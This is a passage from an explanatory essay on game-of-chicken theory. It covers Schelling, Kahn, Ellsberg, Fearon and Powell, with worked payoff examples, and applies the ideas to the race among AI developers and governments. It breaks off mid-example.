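# The strategic value of appearing reckless in games of chicken over AI

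## What is a game of chicken, and what did Schelling see in it?

The game of chicken is a model of conflict from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players want something that only one of them can have. Each would most like the other to give way, but if neither does, both get the worst result. American strategists of the 1950s and 1960s used the game to think about nuclear crises, and they noticed that a player can beat an equally strong but more careful opponent by seeming ready to accept the disaster. Some people now apply the same reasoning to the companies and governments building advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

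The game is named after a sport in which two drivers head towards each other down the middle of a road. Each can stand firm (keep straight) or yield (swerve). If one driver yields alone, he is the "chicken" and the other wins. If both yield, they draw, and if both stand firm, they crash. The game is chicken whenever each driver ranks winning first, then a draw, then losing, and the crash last. The payoffs can be any numbers that keep this order. In each cell, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

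| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

A should yield if he is sure that B will stand firm, because losing one point is better than losing a thousand, and stand firm if he is sure that B will yield. So the game has two stable outcomes, in which one driver stands firm and the other yields. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only his own choice. A draw, in which both yield, is unstable because either driver could have won by standing firm. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. With these numbers, each stands firm one time in a thousand, and they crash one time in a million.

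The drivers face identical payoffs, so the table doesn't show which one will win. The winner is whichever driver first convinces the other that he will not swerve.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell brought the game of chicken into the nuclear debate in 1959 to condemn "brinkmanship". Critics had given that name to the policy of John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, who had described going to the verge of war without getting into it as a necessary art. Russell thought the policy was no wiser than the boys' game with cars, and he blamed both sides. They might play a few times without harm, he wrote, but one day losing face would seem worse than annihilation to both governments at once.

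### The wheel, the slope and the lunatic

Thomas Schelling (1980), an American economist, was more interested in how anybody manages to win. His book *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, deals with threats that hurt the person who carries them out. A government that answers an invasion with nuclear weapons invites its own destruction, so once the invasion has happened it would rather do something else, and the invader knows that. The threat is useful only if it prevents the invasion, and it can do that only if the invader believes it. A driver who threatens not to swerve has the same problem, because everyone knows that the driver would rather swerve than crash.

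Writers on chicken often fail to distinguish three ways out of this difficulty, perhaps because the most famous story about the game contains all of them. Herman Kahn, another American nuclear strategist, told it in *On Escalation* (1965). In it, a skilful player gets into the car visibly drunk, wearing glasses so dark he can hardly see. Once the car is moving fast, he throws the steering wheel out of the window.

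Throwing out the steering wheel is a commitment, meaning a visible step that removes or penalises one's own option to yield. The driver who does it may be sane and may dread the crash as much as anyone, but he can no longer turn, so the other driver must turn to avoid it. Schelling's military example is the American garrison in Europe, whose acknowledged purpose was to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether or not it wished to be involved. Kahn also saw that the trick fails if the opponent isn't looking, and fails badly if the opponent has just thrown out his own wheel.

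Schelling's more original idea concerns threats that can be carried out without anyone deciding to do so. Ordinarily, he argues, a threatener must say that he *will* act, because saying that he *may* admits that he still has a choice, and the enemy can guess what he will choose. But the last step may be partly out of his control. A false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread message can turn a crisis into a war that both governments were trying to avoid. Schelling called the use of such a danger against an adversary a threat that leaves something to chance. Such a threat can be credible even if nobody prefers war. In a game of chicken, the equivalent is speeding up on an icy road, where a driver who still has his steering wheel and fully intends to swerve may hit you anyway.

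Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than a sharp cliff edge where someone could calmly decide whether to jump. Neither the person on the slope nor the onlookers can judge exactly how secure his footing is, and he is roped to his adversary. In a later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), the rope joins two mountain climbers. If the edge is plain and the ground solid, neither climber can scare the other by going near it. Loose stones and gusts of wind make going near it frightening, because a climber might then fall by accident and pull the other down with him. Brinkmanship, on this account, is deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side yields first.

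The risk has to be real, so a government has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure of keeping control. Schelling remarks that it can't just announce that it was about 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. He compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the threat is hard to believe. Rocking the boat is much more impressive, because it may tip over.

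The boat also illustrates the difference between deterrence and compellence, a term Schelling introduced in *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting something, while compellence uses a threat to make someone do something or stop doing it. Deterrence is usually easier. If I park my car across your road, you decide whether we collide. If you want me to move, you must somehow commit yourself to hitting me unless I do, and often the only way to do that is to start driving at me. A compeller therefore tends to create the danger first and let the other side end it by complying.

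But nobody who shares a boat wants to begin a *certain* disaster, so the compeller needs a small chance of a large one. Schelling imagines a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with odds known to the enemy, and on the wrong number the box starts a total war. Its owner can't switch it off until the enemy complies. The enemy needs some time to comply, and the owner runs the same risk meanwhile, so a box that is too likely to go off defeats its own purpose. In the preceding chapter, Schelling gives the algebra for a simpler threat that may go off by accident. The chance must be high enough that the target would rather comply, and low enough that the threatener still expects to gain. The best threat is just above the minimum, and with some payoffs no threat meets both conditions. A footnote adds that the more automatic the box, the safer the tactic may be, because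 the enemy has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

If Moscow provokes a crisis and no war follows, it has learned very little about how dangerous the crisis was. Schelling compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is no evidence that the game is safe.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling summed up these ideas by describing nuclear diplomacy as a "competition in risk taking", a test of nerve more than of force. To win, a side must be willing to bear more of the shared danger than its opponent, or at least be thought willing, but it need not have the stronger local army. Both sides can be entirely clear-headed as they compete, so seeming crazy is only one way to win.

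Daniel Ellsberg examined that way most directly. In 1959, twelve years before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, he was a young economist giving a series of public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the printed version of his lecture of 10 March 1959, sets up a small game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish it. Punishing hurts the threatener too, so the threat is hard to believe, and the lecture offers four techniques for overcoming this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler actually was irrational. The first two techniques are commitments, like throwing away the steering wheel in Kahn's example, and only the last requires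 appearing mad.

A later lecture in the series, "The Political Uses of Madness", was devoted to that technique. The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), credits the lecture with the first full statement of the idea and points out that it describes two quite different madmen. One is unpredictable, so the victim comes to think that he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". If war would be terrible enough, a 1 per cent chance of it may be sufficient. The other is entirely predictable and reasons well, but from payoffs and expectations the victim would never have guessed. For instance, he may be indifferent to the costs of war or unable to accept anything short of total victory.

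Ellsberg told McManus that he had intended a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not advice. In the spring of 1959, when Harvard's student newspaper reported one of his lectures as a verdict on the Berlin crisis, he protested in *To the Editors of the CRIMSON* that all six lectures were an abstract analysis of the role of threats in bargaining. According to History News Network, he also gave talks on blackmail and madness that year to Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard, a decade before Kissinger went to work for Richard Nixon, the president who named the madman strategy.

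The three methods depend on the other driver believing different things. He can check whether a wheel is lying on the road or whether the road is icy, though people will disagree about how slippery the ice is. It is much harder for him to tell whether his opponent is mad, and a sane opponent who is only acting can still swerve at the last second. Schelling allowed that a reputation for cool rationality can be a handicap in bargaining, but he was wary of the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing". He thought it made sense when the enemy is guessing about events that neither side controls. If the enemy is guessing only about the threatener's motives, he may well guess that the threatener would rather not act.

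### Four reasons why an actor may look reckless

A driver in the opposite lane can see only that the other car isn't turning. Its driver may have any of four reasons for going straight, which call for quite different remedies.

A driver may keep straight because he thinks a crash is unlikely. If B believes that two cars going straight will collide only once in ten thousand tries, then by the table's points he loses a tenth of a point on average (1,000 divided by 10,000) when he goes straight against a firm opponent, and a whole point when he swerves, so he keeps straight. He fears a crash as much as A does, and he would swerve if someone showed him that the road was narrower than he thought. His choice rests on a judgement about facts. People who make that judgement reject the word "reckless", and they are right to do so if they are right about the facts.

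Or B may mind disaster less. If a crash costs B only half a point, standing firm is his better choice whatever A does, and if A knows this, A has to yield. B's payoffs are then no longer those of chicken, though A's still are. Ellsberg's predictable madman, who cares little about the costs of war, is one example. Someone who enjoys a gamble is roughly another, although McManus lists appetite for risk separately from a low cost of war.

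The driver who values winning more makes the same choice for a different reason. He may hate the thought of a crash, but he hates the thought of losing more (say, minus 2,000). In politics this is probably the most respectable of the four reasons, because the prize can be a nation's independence or the defeat of a tyranny. His preference also depends on what he thinks the opponent would do with a victory, so reassurance about that might change his mind when evidence about the road would not.

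Finally, the driver may be unable to stop because he no longer has a steering wheel or working brakes, or because he has handed the car to someone else. McManus describes leaders who might launch an attack in a moment of anger, without weighing the consequences, and anger like that can also leave a leader unable to stop. Arguments about the danger don't help in these cases, even when the driver agrees with them.

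The standard measure in the theory is a player's critical risk, the highest chance of disaster at which he still prefers standing firm to yielding. A driver who minds disaster less, or values winning more, has a high critical risk. A driver who thinks disaster unlikely may have an ordinary critical risk but believe the actual chance of disaster is far below it. For a driver who cannot stop, comparing the two no longer matters. Anyone who wants to change the driver's mind needs to know which kind of driver he is facing, though an opponent who only wants to avoid the crash may not care.

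In the contest over AI, each player can race or show restraint. There are few players, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and the two governments. Many of them have publicly accepted that AI could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That November the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models might do catastrophic harm.

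Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has dismissed the fear of extinction outright and would see nothing reckless in building quickly. The signatories can't quite say that, because each is an informed actor, one that knows and accepts that advanced AI carries a risk of catastrophe. They may still think the risk is small, or that it would be smaller if they built advanced AI before their rivals did. Outsiders can't easily tell that belief from a strong wish to win, and some of the people who hold it may not be able to either.

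## When does a higher tolerance for disaster make the other side yield?

Suppose that A and B, the drivers from the first table, know everything about each other, including how much each dreads a crash. A draw is still worth 0, a win +1 and a loss −1. But a crash is now worth −4 to A and −10 to B, so A has the higher tolerance for disaster.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
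| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −4, −10 |

Each driver's number measures how bad a crash would be for him relative to his stake in winning, so A's 4 could come from a weak fear of crashing or a strong wish to win. The numbers don't mean that A would be less badly hurt than B.

Let *q* be the chance that B stands firm. If A stands firm, he loses 4 points with probability *q* and otherwise gains 1, which averages 1 − 5*q*. If A yields, he loses 1 point with probability *q* and otherwise draws, which averages −*q*. Standing firm is better for A when 1 − 5*q* is greater than −*q*, which means *q* is below a quarter. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/*C* for a player who loses *C* points in a crash. This threshold, the critical risk, is 25 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B.

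Before "critical risk" was applied to chicken, Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used it for the chance of an American nuclear attack at which the Soviet Union would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. A government that does better by striking first than by being struck has a reason to attack when it fears an attack. Ellsberg therefore wanted both sides to have high critical risks, so that neither would launch its missiles because of a doubtful warning. In chicken, by contrast, fear that the other side will stand firm is a reason to back down, so a high critical risk makes a player less likely to yield.

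### Why recklessness alone can backfire

In the game's mixed equilibrium, where both drivers choose at random, A stands firm less often than B and wins less often, even though A can put up with more danger.

A will choose at random only if standing firm and yielding are equally good for him, which requires B to stand firm exactly 25 per cent of the time. For the same reason, B will choose at random only if A stands firm exactly 10 per cent of the time. Each driver's rate therefore depends on how much the other driver fears a crash, so B, who fears it more, stands firm two and a half times as often as A.

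Now let A become more reckless, so that a crash costs him only 2 points. B's cost stays at 10.

| In the mixed equilibrium | Crash costs A 4 | Crash costs A 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | 10% | 10% |
| B stands firm | 25% | 50% |
| A wins | 7.5% | 5% |
| B wins | 22.5% | 45% |
| Both yield | 67.5% | 45% |
| Crash | 2.5% | 5% |
| A's average payoff | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| B's average payoff | −0.10 | −0.10 |

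A has halved his fear of the crash, and he stands firm exactly as often as before. B stands firm twice as often, the chance of a crash doubles, and A's average loss doubles with it. B is no worse off. (Both drivers would do better to toss a coin for the win and obey it, which would give each an average of 0 and no crashes.)

If A's crash cost falls further, his position keeps getting worse until the cost drops below 1 point. At a cost of 1.1, B stands firm 91 per cent of the time and A loses 0.91 points on average. Below 1, A would rather crash than yield, so the mixed equilibrium no longer exists. B has to yield, and A gains his point every time.

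The political scientist George Tsebelis made this kind of result well known in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which criticised the habit of treating a reasoning opponent like the weather. He called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. His main example, speeding, shows how changing one player's payoffs changes the opponent's behaviour. A bigger fine may reduce speeding at first, but the police then have less reason to patrol. Drivers notice, and in equilibrium they speed as often as before while the police patrol less.

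Tsebelis proved this for games in which no pair of fixed choices is stable. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that it holds only in some games. It holds in the mixed equilibrium of chicken, as the arithmetic above shows. But it is unclear whether real opponents would ever play that equilibrium, because chicken also has two stable outcomes in which one driver wins.

Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, gives a reason for taking the mixed equilibrium seriously. In the other two equilibria one side always submits, and if both sides knew which it would be, there would be no crisis to explain. Slantchev's example has the same payoffs as the one here, except that each side's payoff from war is −5. Each side then escalates 20 per cent of the time. The status quo survives in 64 per cent of cases and war follows in 4 per cent, or in 11 per cent of the cases where at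 least one side escalates. Two well-informed governments that both want peace can therefore go to war without either making a mistake.

But in a footnote Slantchev suggests seeing what happens when war is extremely bad for one side. Suppose the first side loses 50 from war and the second still loses 5. The first side goes on escalating 20 per cent of the time, while its opponent cuts back to 2 per cent. So the side with far more to fear from war gets its way in about 20 per cent of cases and gives way in fewer than 2 per cent, which is hard to believe of real crises.

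The mixed equilibrium of chicken is also less stable than the one in Tsebelis's game between drivers and police. When drivers speed more, the police patrol more, and then drivers speed less, so each side's adjustments offset the other's. Tsebelis argues that people who just copy whatever has worked best lately would reach the same equilibrium. In chicken the adjustments reinforce each other. If B stands firm 24 per cent of the time instead of 25, A does better by always standing firm. When B notices, he does better by always yielding, which gives A even more reason to stand firm. If B stands firm slightly more than 25 per cent of the time, the same process ends with B winning every time. Two players who start near the mixed equilibrium and learn from experience will therefore tend to move away from it.

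So the awkward result is a reason not to infer that whoever fears disaster less must prevail. Schelling's claim depends on more than a difference in fear.

### Moving first

A's higher tolerance for disaster can make B yield if A commits first and B sees the commitment. If A has visibly thrown away his steering wheel, B must choose between losing 1 point by yielding and losing 10 by crashing, so he yields. A then gets +1, compared with −0.25 in the mixed equilibrium.

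But B could do the same. If B throws his wheel out of the window first, A must choose between losing 1 by yielding and losing 4 by crashing, so he yields too. A terrified driver beats a reckless one if he commits first, so commitment alone can't explain why recklessness would help.

Recklessness makes commitment easier. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a buyer bargaining for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. He then shows the seller the bet. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

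The drivers could put up forfeits in the same way. A needs a forfeit of more than 3 points to make sure he won't swerve, because he would then lose more by yielding to a firm opponent than the 4 points he would lose in a crash. B needs more than 9. A small forfeit may be worse than none. If A would forfeit only 2 points by swerving, his critical risk rises to 75 per cent, but he might still swerve. In the mixed equilibrium, B would then stand firm 75 per cent of the time, and A would usually swerve and lose his forfeit.

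Schelling noticed that such a device can easily fail. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The bet then only moves the bargaining to the third party, and it works if he is harder to reach or persuade.

In a footnote about right of way on the roads, Schelling suggests that the winner may be the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against an accident. That driver no longer has a reason to avoid one, so the other must give way. The other driver can't copy him, because no company would insure a second driver against a collision with the first. Buying the insurance both commits the first driver and makes him reckless, because everyone can see that he would now rather crash than yield.

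Two drivers in a game of chicken may collide if both can commit themselves and neither can see what the other is doing. Schelling describes a similar problem between two bargainers who negotiate by mail and can each make a binding offer. An offer binds its sender when he signs it, but the other bargainer learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers before reading each other's letters, and then there is no sale. A bargainer who is known to be unable to receive mail has an advantage, because no letter can deter him from signing his own.

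Suppose A and B face this problem, and they draw if neither commits. If A commits and B has not, A wins, but if B already has, they crash. These payoffs are the same as in the original game, so A should commit if he thinks there is less than a 25 per cent chance that B already has, and B should commit if he thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that A already has. The race to commit is therefore another game of chicken, played earlier and with less information.

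### Choosing between two stable outcomes

Even if neither driver can move first, they may settle on one of the two outcomes in which somebody wins. To do that, they need a reason to expect the same outcome, and A's lower fear, which both know about, could be that reason.

In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test for such cases, called risk dominance. For each stable outcome, the test takes the amount each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it, and multiplies the two amounts. Players who are unsure of each other should settle on the outcome with the larger product, because they have more to lose by departing from it.

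If A stands firm and B yields, A would lose 1 point by yielding instead, because he would get a draw rather than a win. B would lose 9 points by standing firm instead, because they would crash. The product of these losses is 9. If B stands firm and A yields, B would lose 1 point by switching and A would lose 3, so the product is 3. The test selects the outcome with the larger product, in which A wins.

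A simple case shows why the multiplication favours A. Suppose that neither driver knows what chance the other puts on his standing firm, and that each treats every figure from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. B will stand firm only if he puts the chance of A's standing firm below 10 per cent, so A reckons that there is a 10 per cent chance of B's standing firm. That is below A's limit of 25 per cent, so he stands firm. By the same reasoning, B reckons that there is a 25 per cent chance of A's standing firm. That is above his own limit of 10 per cent, so he yields. In the mixed equilibrium the two percentages are the other way round, with A standing firm 10 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent.

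In this two-by-two game, with these points for winning, drawing and losing, the driver with the higher critical risk always wins under the test. This restores the result most people expect, that a higher tolerance for disaster makes the other side yield. But only the ranking matters, so A gains nothing when his loss from a crash falls from 4 to 2, because his critical risk was already higher. If B's loss then falls below 2, B has the higher critical risk and A should yield. If the two losses are equal, the test gives no winner.

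Risk dominance also depends on an assumption about how uncertain people form expectations, which doesn't follow from the payoffs and the players' rationality alone. A different expectation about who will yield is just as stable once both players share it. Biologists study the same game, which they call hawk–dove, in animals contesting a territory. Usually the occupant stands firm and the intruder leaves, but in one species of spider the occupant leaves. Similarly, a reckless newcomer may lose to a cautious incumbent because both expect the incumbent to stand firm.

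### When chance causes the crash

So far, the drivers crash only if both decide to stand firm. On the icy road, either A or B can still yield, but there is a chance *r* that they will skid into each other before the other driver gives way.

If A stays in, he loses 4 points with probability *r* and otherwise wins 1, for an average of 1 − 5*r*. If he yields while B is still coming, he loses 1 point for certain. He prefers to stay in when 1 − 5*r* is greater than −1, which is when *r* is below 40 per cent. For a player who would lose *C* points in a crash, the limit is 2/(1 + *C*). For B, who would lose 10, it is 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

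Both limits are higher than the critical risks of 25 and 10 per cent because yielding has become less attractive. In the first game, A could yield and still draw if B yielded too, so standing firm could gain him at most 1 point, the difference between a draw and a win. A crash would leave him 3 points worse off than losing. On the icy road, B is still in the contest, so if A yields he loses. Staying in can now gain him 2 points, the difference between losing and winning, while a crash is still 3 points worse than losing, so he will accept a higher risk of crashing.

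A driver who can choose a draw instead of the contest should accept much less danger. He should start only if *r* is below 1/(1 + *C*), which is 20 per cent for A and 9 per cent for B. Once the draw is no longer available, each driver will accept about twice the danger he would have accepted at the start.

Slantchev distinguishes strategic uncertainty, which comes from an opponent's choices, from environmental uncertainty, such as a storm that may sink a troopship on its way to an island. Tsebelis's warning applies to strategic uncertainty, where a change in A's payoffs can change what B does. Ice is more like the storm, because it doesn't get more slippery when A becomes braver. That removes one way A's recklessness could backfire.

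Any danger between 18 and 40 per cent now favours A, because he would rather run it than lose, while B would rather lose than run it, even if B were certain that A would yield immediately afterwards. Suppose that the drivers take turns, and that on each turn a driver can either yield or stay in and expose both of them to a danger of crashing. The danger is 5 per cent on the first turn, which is B's, and rises by five percentage points each turn.

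On the fifth turn the danger would be 25 per cent, which is above B's limit, so B would yield. A knows this, so on the fourth turn he would stay in at 20 per cent, since he is one step from winning and well inside his own limit. B knows that too, so on the third turn he would do better to yield at once than to run a 15 per cent danger and then a further 20 per cent, only to yield on the fifth. The same reasoning applies on the first turn, so B yields immediately and neither driver runs any risk.

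This is the cleanest case for the value of a higher tolerance for disaster, because A needs no commitment and no convention in his favour. But it depends on the risk in each period rising over time. Schelling mentions a threat that exposes both sides to a 1 per cent risk of disaster for every week in which the enemy fails to comply. At that constant rate, the total risk reaches 18 per cent after twenty weeks and 40 per cent after fifty-one. B would hold out if he expected A to give up within twenty weeks. After twenty safe weeks he could reason the same way again, because the risk he has already survived no longer counts. He never reaches a point where he must yield whatever he expects A to do, so either driver could win, as in the original game. It therefore matters a good deal that Schelling's slope gets steeper. Schelling also compared American forces in Europe to a series of trip wires,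 each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of war rising as the enemy moves from one wire to the next.

In the example, both sides know everything, so B gives way before anything dangerous happens. Real crises do become dangerous, and the usual explanation is that neither side knows the other's limit, which gives both a reason to bluff.

### What the reckless side needs

A's tolerance can help him only if B knows about it. As Kahn warned, throwing away the steering wheel is no use if the opponent isn't looking. A then loses 4 points in a crash, when he could have yielded and lost 1.

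B must also believe A's display, though he doesn't have to be certain. Suppose he thinks A is either committed or pretending, and that a pretender would swerve. B should yield once he thinks it more than 10 per cent likely that A is committed. If B made the same display, A would hold out until he thought it 25 per cent likely that B was committed. So a higher tolerance for disaster also makes a player harder to frighten, and a cautious opponent may yield to a threat that he thinks is probably a bluff.

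Even an opponent who is convinced may be unable to yield. He may have gone too far to stop, or he may not control the drivers. Schelling thought this was a good reason to threaten a risk of war rather than certain war. A government that has promised all-out war to an enemy who can't stop must either start the war or lose its credibility. If it has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can take that risk, with odds of nineteen to one that it will escape. But the threat is weaker, because the enemy's risk falls along with the government's own.

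Finally, B must not have committed himself already. If B has, then unless A would actually prefer the crash, his reputation for recklessness does not help him and he has to swerve.

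## How can a show of recklessness be believed?

Cautious drivers gain from being thought reckless, just as reckless ones do. If B yielded to anybody who said "I won't swerve", every cautious driver would say it, and B would soon stop believing it.

The American political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this problem part of the answer to a larger puzzle. War is expensive, so two governments that agree about its likely result ought to prefer a deal on similar terms. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives them more than that. Fearon's explanation of why they may fight anyway is that each government knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and each has a reason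 to misrepresent them. (His other main explanation is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.)

In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to take from another, which then accepts the loss or goes to war. Before the first state decides, the threatened state can announce anything without penalty. If one announcement would lead the taker to take less than another would, the threatened state would always make that announcement, whether or not it was willing to fight, so the taker would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that, unless the taker picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk.

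His main example is July 1914, when German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but a bluffing Russia would have said the same, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the ambassador in London reported that Britain might fight too, the German chancellor worried that Britain and France might promise support merely to avoid alienating Russia.

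Trager (2010) gives talk a bigger role in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. In his model, a threatened state can back down or refuse, but it can also look for allies, build up its arms or strike first. Under these conditions, an adversary's cheap talk can change the threatened state's beliefs, plausibly because hostile words may provoke such a reaction, which a state that cared little about the dispute would rather avoid. Fearon also allows that states that deal with each other repeatedly may have a reputation to lose.

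### What would a cautious driver pay?

Fearon's solution is a signal with enough of a downside that a less resolved state might not want to send it. Any display of recklessness can therefore be tested by asking whether the downside would deter a cautious actor from copying it.

Fearon's later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset that he can't recover whatever happens next, such as by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer only if he backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. In the equilibria of Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

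Burning money is a poor signal of recklessness, because a cautious driver would burn more of it than a reckless one. Suppose that B will go straight unless A changes his mind by burning money in front of him. If A is cautious and would lose 10 points in a crash, then without the display he yields and loses 1 point. If A is reckless and would lose only half a point in a crash, then without the display he goes straight and loses that half point. Either type of driver wins 1 point if the display makes B yield. A successful display is therefore worth 2 points to the cautious driver and 1.5 to the reckless one.

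Sunk costs are better evidence of how much somebody wants to win. Imagine a driver who would also lose 10 points in a crash, but who gains 20 by winning and loses 20 by yielding. He would rather crash than yield, so a successful display takes him from −10 to +20, a gain of 30 points. If he burns 3 points on the display, the ordinary cautious driver would lose more than he gained by copying him. Willingness to waste money is evidence that someone values the prize highly, which may explain a high tolerance for disaster, but it isn't evidence that they mind disaster less.

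If A ties its hands by putting up a large enough forfeit for swerving, B doesn't need to know whether A is cautious or reckless, because either kind of driver would then go straight.

A loses nothing from the forfeit if B yields, but crashes if B stands firm anyway. If A would lose the contest without the forfeit, the same arithmetic as on the icy road applies. A driver who loses 10 in a crash should tie his hands only if the chance of a crash is below 18 per cent, and a driver who loses 4 should do so only if it is below 40 per cent. When the chance is between those figures, only the more reckless driver will tie his hands, so B also learns which sort of driver A is. When it is below 18 per cent, both sorts will, so B can't tell them apart.

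Many real signals combine an expense that can't be recovered with a stronger incentive to stand firm. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government must pay for mobilisation whatever the outcome, but that mobilising also makes victory more likely if war comes, which makes standing firm more attractive. When Slantchev modelled both effects together, bluffing became possible again.

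Observers might also take a show of force as a sign of weakness, since weak states have the most need to look strong. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) describes a model of this by the economist Barry Nalebuff. An actor can do something tough, which brings a known benefit of 1/4 and a cost between 0 and 1 that only he knows. Observers try to guess the cost, and a reputation for having a low one is worth up to 1/2.

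In one equilibrium, everyone with a cost below 1/2 acts, and observers rightly take action as a sign of strength. In another, nobody acts, because observers would assume that anyone who did was one of the weakest and overeager. That belief is hard to defend. An actor with a cost above 1/2 would lose by acting even if it earned the best possible reputation, so sensible observers should conclude that anyone who acts has a cost of at most 1/2. That is no worse than their estimate of someone who does nothing, so anyone with a cost below 1/4 would act.

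O'Neill adds that weak and strong players may both make a display when it is easy to make and doing nothing would look weak. The display then doesn't show which players are strong, but leaving it out would still hurt a player.

### Bidding with risk

Fearon notes that an action that creates a real danger of war can easily be a credible signal of resolve, since a resolved state is less afraid to take it than an unresolved one. A rational government may therefore run a risk it dislikes to prove that it would fight.

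Robert Powell, an American political scientist, turned Schelling's competition in risk taking into a series of formal models. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) contains the simplest. Two states are in a crisis that becomes more likely to run out of control the longer it lasts, and each decides only how long to stay in. A state's resolve is the highest risk it would run if that were sure to bring victory. It equals (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the gain from winning, *s* the cost of submitting and *d* the cost of disaster. For the drivers on the icy road, this gives 2/5 and 2/11, which are their limits of 40 and 18 per cent.

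Powell compares the crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The state willing to bid more wins, unless disaster comes first, but both states run the risk that the loser was willing to accept. Even if neither knows the other's exact resolve, the less resolved state never bids when both know which one it is, just as B yielded at once on the icy road.

A crisis therefore needs doubt about which state is more resolved. Each state starts by thinking that the other may soon quit. As the risk rises, the least resolved opponents would already have quit, so each state concludes that a rival still in the crisis is more resolved than it first seemed. Eventually one of them decides that the danger is too high and the other too unlikely to quit. States normally stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks it equally likely that the other's resolve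 is above or below 10 per cent. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding on longer would add danger without guaranteeing a win.

In Powell's model, a state with a reputation for toughness does better on average, because its opponent quits earlier and it can safely push a little harder. A state with less resolve can therefore beat one with more if its reputation is fiercer. Powell applies this to rogue states, which he defines as more determined to prevail and so more willing to run risks. The United States is less likely to intervene the more roguish it believes an adversary to be. But Powell takes these reputations as given, so his model shows how much a state gains from being thought reckless, not how it could come to be thought so.

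When an adversary who seemed weak begins to look tougher, the chance of disaster first rises, because it becomes less clear who will give way. It then falls once the adversary is clearly the tougher of the two.

Powell also shows that a state can increase its resolve by buying missile defences. If a defence halves the harm from an attack, the *d* in his formula halves, and a driver with equivalent protection would raise their limit from 18 to 33 per cent. This resembles Schelling's driver who buys full insurance, and it is believable to the extent that the opponent can check how well the protection works. In Powell's calculations, better defences raise the chance that a nuclear weapon strikes the United States until they become extremely effective, because Washington takes greater risks when it has them.

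### Why the more resolved side may lose

Powell's earlier work gives less reason to think that greater resolve helps a state. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book, states compete by taking risks until one finds the risk too high and withdraws, as in his later model. But in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), the states bargain in turns, and each is unsure of the other's resolve. He found that the more resolved state may not prevail, and that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and even leave it worse off on average. He called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

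The trouble is that each side draws conclusions from the other's moves. Suppose a challenger disputes something held by a defender who is thought to be tough. Only a tough challenger seems likely to do that, so the challenge is evidence of toughness, and even a tough defender may give way. But if defenders give way, weaker states will challenge too, and a challenge will no longer be good evidence of toughness. In the resulting equilibrium, some players act at random.

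A game much simpler than Powell's shows how more resolve can mean fewer victories. B holds something that A may challenge him for. There is a one in ten chance that A is reckless and would rather crash than back down. Otherwise, A would back down if B held out. Without a challenge, both get 0. If B yields to a challenge, he loses 1 and A gains 1. If B holds out, he gains 1 and A loses 1 if A was bluffing, but they crash if A was reckless.

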